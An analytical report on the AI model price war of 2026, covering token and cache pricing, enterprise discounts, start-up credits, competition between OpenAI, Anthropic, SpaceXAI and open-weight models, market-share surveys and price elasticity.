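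The size of a cut also depends on which tokens a customer uses. Anthropic left Fable 5.1's input and output prices unchanged and cut only the price of cache reads, by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. The session in the table gets 44% cheaper, because the customer still pays $7 for input and output. To save 70%, a customer would need cache reads to make up about 93% of the bill before the cut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises prices 50% below those of GPT-5.6 Terra, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) points out that the reduction differs by type of token. The price fell by 50% for input, 58% for output and 75% for cache reads, so the session costs a third of what it did.

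Prices have fallen furthest for the cheapest models. The price of the session fell 91%, from $1.80 on Luna in June to $0.17 on its successor in September. It fell 55% on Anthropic's top public model between June and November, and 44% on OpenAI's Astra in eleven weeks.

### How many tokens does a task take?

The effective price also depends on how many tokens a model uses on a job, which can change from one version to the next. A new model may reason for longer, take more steps, or divide the same text into more tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same rates as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

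A model with a higher price per token can cost the same per task if it uses fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price. But Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis measurements reported by the software company MindStudio, so the cost per task was about the same. Astra would still cost more for short questions, where there are fewer tokens to save.

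According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that this figure combines lower rates with fewer tokens per task. Rates fell by only 20% for work that doesn't use the cache, so customers save 40% on that work only if the model also uses a quarter fewer tokens. The lower rates alone make the coding session in the table 44% cheaper, because it relies heavily on cache reads, whose price fell by 60%.

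The 40% figure also assumes default settings. Customers can change the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons about a task. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs more than the old one at maximum effort. Customers with the hardest problems are the most likely to raise the effort, so their bills could go up even though the list price fell.

Labs tend to quote cost per task when it favours them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Terra at maximum effort costs about a ninth as much per task as Opus 5.5, because its tokens are a quarter of the price and it is "over three times as token efficient". A quarter of the price and a third of the tokens would reduce the cost to a twelfth, so the efficiency presumably applies to only some of the tokens. A buyer can compare the costs by running a sample of its own work through both models and checking the invoices.

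### How far have average prices fallen?

List prices also don't reflect which models customers choose. If a company moves half its work from Astra to Luna, the average price it pays falls a long way even if neither lab changes its prices. Two companies that handle many businesses' AI spending have published average prices that include the effect of such switches.

In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, published on 11 November 2026, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in October. There is little reason to expect prices to keep falling at that rate, which would bring them down 94% in a year. October was the first full month after the September releases, so a year's worth of price reductions reached customers at nearly the same time.

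Woolf reports that Vercel, a web hosting company that also passes customers' requests on to many labs' models, found that its average cost per token had fallen 57% by its October report, to 43.3% of the April 2026 level. That is about 13% a month if spread evenly over half a year. Starting in April makes the fall look larger, because OpenAI doubled its main price that month. Still, such a large fall across all of the platform's mixed traffic suggests that the cuts reached ordinary customers, not only those who switched to each new model on the first day.

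Average prices like these can fall when agents do more of the work, even if labs don't change their rates. At GPT-5.6 Sol's June prices, the coding session used 10.3 million tokens and cost $9.00, an average of $0.87 per million. A shorter session with the same input and output but only 5 million cache reads would use 5.3 million tokens and cost $6.50, or $1.23 per million. The longer session's average price is 29% lower, although the customer pays more in total. If Ramp and Vercel count cache reads like other tokens, part of the fall they measure could come from agents working for longer.

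### What do customers pay below the list price?

Large customers rarely pay the published rates. Managers at three software companies told The Information that their committed-spend contracts gave them discounts of about 15% (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*). More than 100 companies spent over $10 million each with Anthropic in the year to June, and more than 1,000 spent over $1 million, so such contracts probably cover a large part of its sales.

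The sellers differ most in what they do when a customer has used up its commitment. Anthropic ends the discount, and the customer must negotiate a new contract or pay more. A company with a 15% discount that uses up a year's commitment by September would pay $1.18 million in October for work that cost $1 million in August. OpenAI lets the discount run for the rest of the calendar month and one month more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually keep it going until the agreement ends, according to a firm that negotiates software contracts for large companies. For a business whose use is growing unpredictably, how long the discount lasts can matter more than its size.

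Parekh writes that OpenAI has also halved the price of new models for customers who use them through intermediaries such as Vercel and OpenRouter. The average price on Vercel may therefore have fallen further than the average for companies that buy directly.

Start-ups get the most generous terms. 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a bidding war over companies in Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises about 200 new start-ups four times a year. In May, OpenAI offered each company $2 million of token credits in return for shares. At about the same time, Anthropic raised its free credits from $30,000 to $500,000 and asked for no shares. OpenAI then made $500,000 of its offer free and let companies choose whether to take the other $1.5 million in return for shares. If both labs give $500,000 to each of 800 companies a year, the credits come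 to $800 million at list prices, but they cost the labs much less because the labs pay only for the computing.

Subscriptions can be discounted even more. The same report cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that someone who used Anthropic's $200 monthly plan to its limit would use tokens worth $8,000 at API prices, or $14,000 on OpenAI's equivalent plan. Few people do, and PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites a lower range, $600 to $1,500 a month, for heavy users of Anthropic's plan. Those users still pay well under half the API rate, which may explain why in April Anthropic stopped some of them from running other companies' agents on flat-rate plans.

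### Did the models become cheaper to run?

On the day of the September releases, both labs said they were cutting prices to pass savings on to customers, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026) in *What AI slowdown?*. There is good reason to believe the savings are real, and OpenAI has published some figures.

The reported efficiency gains are too small to explain the largest price cut, though. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) announced the 80% cut to Luna and credited years of efficiency work. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped reduce serving costs by 20% by rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips, and that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they lower the cost of serving it by about 30%.

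Suppose Luna's price was $100 for some amount of work before the cut and $20 afterwards. If the cost of serving fell by 30% and $20 still covers it, the old cost was at most $20 ÷ 0.7, or about $29, and the old gross margin was at least 71%. So either Luna had a very high margin to begin with, OpenAI made large savings that it did not quantify, or it now sells Luna at a loss. A 71% margin would not be unusual in this business, since The Information reported that Anthropic had told a partner its own was about 75%. At a 75% margin, Luna's cost would have fallen from $25 to $17.50, and OpenAI's gross profit on the same work from $75 to $2.50.

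OpenAI did not lower Sol's price that day, although Sol ran on the same improved systems. Instead, it offered Sol's customers a mode that was up to two and a half times faster at double the price. Three weeks later it did cut Sol's price, but as a promotion. The notice on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, promised the lower rates until at least 21 November. A lab that has permanently lowered its costs does not need to put an end date on its lower price. Savings of this kind seem to have limited how far OpenAI could cut prices, while something else decided which prices it cut and when.

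### Are the two labs reacting to each other?

In the economic model known as Bertrand competition, two companies sell the same product and compete only on price. Suppose two labs sell equally good models for $4 per million tokens, and serving costs each of them $2. If one lowers its price to $3.90, it earns ten cents less per million tokens but takes nearly all of its rival's customers. The rival then does better to charge $3.80 than to sell almost nothing. Each lab keeps gaining by undercutting the other until the price is near $2, which leaves both with almost nothing towards the cost of training.

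The cost of training doesn't stop the process, because the lab has already spent that money whatever it charges.

In June Google cut the price of its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and Reuters reported that OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut prices too. At the end of the month Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, at $2 and $10, and planned to raise the price later. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its own mid-range model, Terra, to $2 and $12. Eleven days later Anthropic made Sonnet's introductory price permanent.

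Both labs released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Neither can have prepared a whole launch in response to the other's that morning, although a price is easy to change late. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a cache price half that of GPT-6 Sol. This cut the price of cached text to 5% of the price of new input, the same ratio as Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, Schenck (2026) notes how recently OpenAI had released the model it replaced. On 9 November Anthropic lowered the price of its top public model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI made the same change to the price of Astra.

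Two labs that buy similar chips and use similar methods might well find savings at the same time, but they are much less likely to arrive independently at the same price twice. Kharazian told *Fortune* that the two labs were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI. The matching prices support his claim of a price war, but they don't show how much profits have suffered, because that also depends on costs.

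### How much pressure comes from open-weight models?

Bertrand competition is harder on frontier labs when a rival seller never paid for training. A company that sells access to one of DeepSeek's open-weight models only has to cover the cost of serving it. If several such companies compete, the model's price should settle close to that cost, and a frontier lab with a model of similar quality cannot charge much more.

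DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads, which Woolf lists. The coding session would cost about 8 cents on it. In June the same session cost $1.80 on OpenAI's cheapest model, 21 times as much. After the July cut it cost a little over four times as much, and after the September release only twice as much. (The models may use different numbers of tokens, so these are ratios of price and not of cost per finished task.)

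When OpenAI announced the July cut, it published its own chart of quality against cost per task, which included DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. Woolf observes that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to V4 Pro. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites pressure from cheaper Chinese models. It adds that labs often wait months after a launch before cutting prices, while OpenAI waited three weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* names another rival to Luna at the new price that isn't open-weight, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

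Competition from open-weight models probably best explains why the price cuts on the cheapest models were so deep. It explains much less about the prices of the most expensive models. The session costs $7.60 on Fable 5.2, about 90 times the price on V4 Flash, and Anthropic still finds buyers. A price cut on a small model can also lead to cuts on mid-priced models. OpenAI suggests using Sol to plan software and Luna to write most of it, and a customer who does this will pay for a more expensive model only where it makes a difference.

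Credits shield the labs from some of this pressure. Christopher Acker, whose company helps others track AI spending, told the *Journal* that he would choose an expensive Anthropic model he could use for free over a cheap Chinese model he had to pay for. A start-up with $1 million of credits has little reason to look at DeepSeek's prices until the credits run out, and by then it may have built its product around Claude or GPT.

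### Are the labs buying customers before they sell shares?

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the *Journal* describes both labs as preparing for a listing. Investors pay for growth, so a lab might accept thin margins for a year to show investors more customers and more use. The start-up credits fit this idea well because they go to companies that pay almost nothing now and may pay a lot later. OpenAI's larger offer also gives it a share in the ones that succeed.

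List price cuts fit this explanation less well. They also go to existing customers who would have paid the old price, which makes them an expensive way to win new ones. Investors also look at margins as well as growth. Parekh thinks the coming listing is one reason for Anthropic to be strict about discounts, because doing so protects its margins. The *Journal* also reported that both labs were under heavy pressure to improve their margins, though they offered the promotions anyway.

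In 2026, Anthropic was ahead with businesses, particularly in coding, and OpenAI was trying to catch up. Consultants who advise on software licences described OpenAI as more aggressive on discounts. A company that is behind has fewer existing customers who must also get the lower price, so it loses less revenue when it cuts prices. This would give OpenAI a reason to discount even if neither lab planned to sell shares.

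### What keeps prices above the cost of serving?

A gross margin of 75% means that a lab charges four times what it costs to serve the customer. Simple price competition would have pushed the margin far lower, so something must have been keeping prices up, at least until the autumn.

A shortage of computing power gives labs less reason to cut prices. In the Bertrand example, the lab that cuts its price can serve everyone who comes. Suppose instead that each lab has enough chips for 60 customers and that 130 want to buy. Both labs can already sell everything they have, so a lab that cuts its price just earns less from the same number of customers. Anthropic was short of computing power for most of 2026, according to Parekh, who gives this as another reason why it stops discounts at the cap. When chips are scarce, a discount on extra use sells capacity that another customer would have bought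 at full price. More efficient models lower the cost of serving each request. They also ease the shortage, and a lab with spare capacity has a reason to cut prices to fill it.

Quality also matters, because the labs do not sell the same product. The coding session costs $5.20 more on Fable 5.2 than on GPT-6.2 Sol, which is about three minutes of work for an engineer who costs the company $100 an hour. A customer who thinks Fable will save the engineer more than three minutes of checking and correcting should pay the higher price. Among Ramp's customers, the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before, even though much cheaper models were available. Quality protects a lab's prices less when another lab can match its model within weeks. Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly equal to its own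 Astra at a fifth of the input and output price, and in November it cut Astra's price.

These two forces help explain the cases where prices held or rose. OpenAI doubled its main price in April, when companies were rapidly adopting coding agents and it had a new model it called its smartest. Anthropic kept the price of Opus at $5 and $25 from November 2025 until September 2026, while several new versions improved the model. Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its counterpart for office work, became more expensive as Anthropic changed how it charged for them.

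Labs can also lower the main price and charge more for something else. OpenAI sells an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times afterwards, according to its price list. It charges 10% more on its newer models to keep customers' data within a region. It is also winding down Flex, an older service at half the standard rate, and will not add new models to it. Background requests to the new models get a smaller discount than Flex gave. Customers may therefore pay more than the main price suggests, whether they need fast responses or can wait.

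Some prices rise because an offer ends. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google scheduled the introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the same rates as Opus 5.5. OpenAI extended its promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol only to 30 November. At full price, the coding session costs nearly four times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol as on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so the increase mainly gives customers a reason to move to the new model.

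New competitors may push prices down further. The share of Ramp's customers that pay SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, partly because it has so much computing power. A rival with spare chips and a good coding model can cut its price and serve everyone who switches, which neither of the two leaders could easily do while chips were scarce.

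## Do lower prices and wider availability win business customers?

OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, according to estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), while OpenAI cut the input price of its main model by 96%. Anthropic made no comparable cut until November 2025, yet it overtook OpenAI with a 32% share. Low prices alone don't keep customers, but OpenAI might have lost even more at its old prices, and these figures predate the price war of 2026.

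### Who leads, and by which measure?

In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses that use Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, according to Kharazian. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Ramp tracks more than 50,000 businesses and counts their card and invoice payments, so the figures don't depend on anyone's memory. But a company with one $20 subscription counts as much as a company that spends $20 million. A business that gets Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp probably doesn't count it as an Anthropic customer. Google's share was only 4.5% in April, and Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) explains that many businesses get Gemini as part of a Google Workspace plan and never pay for it separately. Ramp also sells a product for managing token spending, so it has a small interest in companies worrying about their AI bills.

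Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) instead estimates shares of spending, with Anthropic receiving 55% of what businesses spend through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed US decision-makers for the report between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). The respondents, about 400 in all, control more than $4 billion in AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic.

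*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). An outside firm picked the executives from its own database, not at random. OpenAI, in which a16z invests, came first. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production, meaning for live work and not just trials, and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models.

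In a fourth survey, Anthropic also ranks behind Google as the platform businesses mainly use to build and run agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October 2026 | Over 50,000 US businesses | Businesses that pay the lab anything | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.5% (April) |
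| Menlo, September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| a16z, published January 2026 | 100 large companies | Companies using the lab's models in production | 44% | 78% | not given |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 162 businesses | Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Ramp's figures are the better guide to which lab has the most customers. Menlo's are closer to what a lab's investors care about, and they depend much more on a few very large buyers.

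### Why did two surveys rank the labs differently in 2025?

Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of API spending in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. The a16z survey, published weeks later, found OpenAI far ahead. Both could be right, because they covered different customers and different purchases.

Wang and colleagues left out coding start-ups, which buy enormous numbers of tokens. Menlo Ventures included start-ups in its mid-2025 survey and found that Claude had 42% of the code-generation market, twice OpenAI's share. Menlo excluded ChatGPT and the labs' other applications from its market estimate that summer. The large companies in the a16z survey relied on OpenAI most for general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

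A lab's market share can depend heavily on which customers are counted. In a made-up example, large companies spend $700 million on models, and 56% of it, or $392 million, goes to OpenAI. Anthropic now gets 15%, or $105 million, which is set below the 18% that the executives expected it to reach in 2026, according to The Decoder. If we also count coding start-ups that spend $500 million, with $400 million going to Anthropic and $50 million to OpenAI, Anthropic has 42% of the total and OpenAI has 37%.

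Payment data fit this explanation. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had the most paying businesses on Ramp in September 2025, at 35.6%, with Anthropic second. In 2025, OpenAI probably had more business customers and Anthropic the ones that used the most tokens. The conflicts of interest still matter, because each investor chose whom to ask and which result to put first. Wang and colleagues did check their results against a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, where around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. That supports their ranking by number of customers, but not their estimate of spending.

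### Did share follow quality, price or availability?

Menlo's estimates go back furthest.

| | End of 2023 | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | | | 20% | 21% | 9% |

The mid-2025 figures are shares of usage, while the later ones are shares of spending. Because Claude was expensive, some of Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% could come from the change of measure.

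Anthropic made its first large gain in 2024, when it doubled its share as some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the best model available, according to Menlo Ventures (quoted in Willison, 2024). When Menlo asked companies why they changed models, 44% named price and 42% named performance. But the next year, Menlo found, developers kept moving to the newest model even when older ones became ten times cheaper. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet.

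In November 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5, cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, and began offering Claude on Microsoft Foundry. Menlo Ventures reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, tripled in the week after the launch. OpenRouter's customers could already get Claude there, so Microsoft's listing can't have caused that increase. The better model and the lower price arrived together, so the timing doesn't show whether one or both caused it.

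Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business adoption on Ramp in April 2026, with 34.4% of businesses against 32.3%. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that Claude had frequent outages and usage limits at the time, and that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks for less money. Some customers evidently accepted worse service at a higher price because they preferred the product.

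OpenAI's price cuts have not clearly won customers back. In August, just after the 80% cut to Luna, the share of Ramp businesses paying for OpenAI rose by only 0.09 points, to 39.8%, while Anthropic's share rose by 0.34 points, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). After the September releases, OpenAI's share was flat in October and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. Anthropic was also cutting prices, so these figures don't show what happens when only one lab does. They also don't measure how much each business buys. Token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, which is slightly more encouraging for OpenAI's strategy.

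(Comparing Ramp's spring figures with its summer ones is risky. OpenAI's reported share rose more than seven points between April and July, of which July itself contributed 0.23. It had barely grown in the whole year to April. Ramp may well have revised its series, so the changes within a single edition are safer to use.)

Cause and effect are also hard to separate because labs may cut prices in response to the threat of losing customers. In mid-July, cheaper models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Kharazian thought this helped explain why there had been no broad price cuts. Two weeks later OpenAI cut prices, apparently before any loss of customers showed up in the payment data.

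Google's case is the best argument that wide availability isn't enough to win business customers. Google owns a cloud platform and an office suite, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early study by the economist Andrey Fradkin, found its models much cheaper on average than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Share of spending understates how much customers use a cheap seller's models, but Google's models were also cheap in 2025, so this probably doesn't explain the fall. Ramp's data could easily fail to show the effect of OpenAI's arrival on Amazon Bedrock in June, because those customers pay Amazon.

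Having the best model doesn't always win over business customers either. Fable 5 was the best model on the market in July and cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Some buyers may have needed more than a month to try Fable 5, but many seem to have thought Anthropic's cheaper models were good enough.

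### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. Suppose a lab lowers its price to a fraction k of what it was, and the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign) is a constant e. Then

new use ÷ old use = k^(−e)

new revenue ÷ old revenue = k^(1−e)

A price cut raises revenue only if e is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a 50% cut and for an 80% cut like Luna's.

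| Elasticity | Use after halving the price | Revenue after halving the price | Revenue after an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.45 times |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 2.16 times | 1.08 times | 1.19 times |
| 2.0 | 4.00 times | 2.00 times | 5.00 times |

The figure of 1.11 comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of this market so far. Three of its four authors work at least partly for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models. Elasticity is hard to measure mainly because better models both cost more and sell more. A simple comparison between models can therefore make customers look indifferent to price when they are paying for quality.

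They solved this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so that differences in price could not reflect differences in the model's ability. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website, with one observation for each host, model and day, or 32,539 in total. The elasticity was 0.55 when they controlled only for the date, 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when they also removed lasting differences between hosts. At that last figure, a host that lowers its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens.

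This response is surprisingly weak, since under Bertrand competition the cheaper host would take nearly all of the business. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers choose one and stop looking. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers may be even less sensitive to price than the estimate suggests. The standard error of 0.22 gives a wide 95% range, from about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes values at which a price cut loses money.

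The estimate of 1.11 is probably too high for a price war between frontier labs. When one host cuts its price, some of the extra tokens it sells are tokens that another host would have sold. When all the hosts cut their prices together, they can't take business from each other, so any extra sales come from new use. OpenAI and Anthropic matched each other's cuts within days or weeks in 2026, so each should expect its sales to grow by something closer to that smaller amount. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open the longer-run effect, since companies need time to find uses for cheaper models and build products around them.

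*State of AI* (2026) compared different models across 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found an even weaker relationship, with a 10% lower price associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. The expensive models were generally the better ones, which is the problem Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. The result is evidence that customers will pay for quality, but a lab can't use it to predict how many tokens it would gain by cutting the price of a given model.

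Neither study explains how quickly use has grown since. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, a 46-fold increase, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). At an elasticity of 1.11, the 57% fall in average cost that Vercel measured between April and October would multiply use by only about 2.5. Most of the growth came from agents, which sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% a year later. Cheaper tokens helped make long agent sessions affordable, but models also had to become good enough to work alone for hours.

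### Do cheap new models take customers from rivals?

Demirer and colleagues also tracked use of other models on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after a successful launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet then displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way.

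Cheap models, by contrast, seemed to add to the use of other models rather than replace it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and inexpensive but not at the frontier, was one example. The clearest is Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in August 2025. It won a very large share of use within a week through subsidised prices and partnerships with coding applications, and one popular application, Roo Code, offered it free. Use of the other leading models continued on its previous trends.

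Twenty days is a short time, and this design cannot rule out that something else happened in the same weeks. Still, the pattern helps explain why the leading supplier on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025, from Anthropic to Google to xAI, even though customers rarely move existing work to a rival. American companies used about twelve times as many tokens from closed models in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). At that rate, last year's work is only about 8% of this year's total, so a lab can keep all its customers and still lose its lead to a rival that gets more of the new work.

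A low price can thus bring in work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Whether it brings in much money is another matter, as the sellers of open-weight models have found. Their average price fell to about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. Between September 2025 and September 2026 they went from 11% to 19% of the tokens that American companies used, but from 6% to 4% of the spending, 岳 reports. The figures are consistent with each other:

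(19 × $0.13) ÷ (19 × $0.13 + 81 × $0.70) = $2.47 ÷ $59.17 = 4.2%

Token-based measures can be very misleading about business customers. In mid-July, Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Chinese models also received 89% of the spending on open-weight models in Menlo's survey, but that was less than 4% of total spending because open-weight models accounted for only 4%. Among businesses on Ramp that paid for AI in August, just 6.4% used any platform that serves such models.

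### Why did spending barely grow while use rose?

Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If the two figures cover roughly the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by about 29%:

1.0165 ÷ 0.79 = 1.287

Customers used the lower prices to get more work done for almost the same money. If the whole increase in use were a response to price, the elasticity would be 1.07, very close to the estimate from OpenRouter. But use was already growing. If it would have grown 10% in October at unchanged prices, the elasticity falls to about 0.67, and the labs earned less than they would have without the price cuts. Longer agent sessions may also account for part of the 21%.

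Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models as prices fell. In 2026, by contrast, the average on Ramp fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53% to 45% within a few weeks in late summer, and some companies told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. A company that makes Terra or Sonnet its default gets most of its savings from that choice, regardless of how the labs price their best models.

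Most of the money also comes from very few customers. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Most of these top customers are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median company in this top 1% spent $10,200 per employee in October, the top tenth spent $801, and the median business spent $16.32, according to Kharazian. If the other 99% of businesses doubled their spending, the labs' revenue from Ramp's customers would rise by 20%, but the gain would disappear if the top 1% cut their spending by a quarter.

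Average AI spending can be much higher than what the typical business spends. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, on an average weighted toward large employers. The median business on Ramp spends at an annual rate of about $196. The two sources probably define AI spending differently, but a few heavy spenders would also produce such a gap. SaaStr reports a similar pattern in Menlo's survey, where the average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned and the median company 1.2 times.

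Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, down from a peak earlier in the summer. Programmers who already use an agent all day may not use it much more when tokens get cheaper. Customer service's share grew fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian doubts that customer service can replace engineering as a source of revenue, since a cheap, fast model is good enough to answer customers' questions.

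Spending per employee in the top 1% fell almost 10% in August, to $7,205. Ramp treated this as a warning for the industry, but noted that many engineers take holidays then. By October, spending was about 40% higher than in August. Both the fall and the recovery are uncertain, because the top 1% is a small group and Ramp revises its estimates as late transactions arrive. Still, the October figure suggests that these customers had not reached their limit.

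### How easily do customers switch?

According to Ramp, 52% of the businesses on its platform that paid Anthropic or OpenAI in April 2026 paid both. Together with each lab's share of Ramp businesses that month, this implies that about 23% of all businesses on Ramp paid both labs, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% paid only OpenAI. About two-thirds of Anthropic's customers on Ramp therefore also paid OpenAI. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another supplier.

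Other evidence suggests that customers are fairly loyal. In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of developers had changed supplier over the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not changed models. The 11% figure is compatible with Ramp's 43%, which covers the customers of one fast-growing lab and may include businesses that had switched more than a year before.

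Companies that pay two labs also don't necessarily divide their work between them. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft Azure records that the share of companies using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those companies still gave over 90% of their work to a single model and were probably trying the others out. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the second model often came from the same lab. Among the large companies in the a16z survey, 81% used three or more model families in tests or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

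An account with a second lab is useful even if a company hardly uses it. The company can credibly threaten to leave its main lab when a contract comes up for renewal, and it has a fallback during an outage. If the second lab lowers its prices, it only has to persuade an existing customer to move some work, because the customer has already approved it as a supplier.

Agents may make switching harder, since a company that moves to another lab's agent platform has to adapt its tools, permissions and tests again. In the survey Marshall reports, 69% of the businesses that used OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's, though the groups were small (75 and 45 businesses). This could matter more to OpenAI in the long run than its place in the spending figures, if businesses that build on its platform also buy its models. Wang and colleagues also see switching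 costs rising. They found that many OpenAI customers still use older models that they adopted early and that work well enough.

### What changes with a third large seller?

In August 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the newsletter The Signal. Two days later, GitHub added Grok 4.6 to its coding assistant, Copilot, and SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another widely used coding tool. SpaceXAI gained a good model, a low price and direct access to customers within one week, so we can't tell from its later growth which mattered most. The company also grew after releasing Grok 4.5 in July without any safety information, as Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports.

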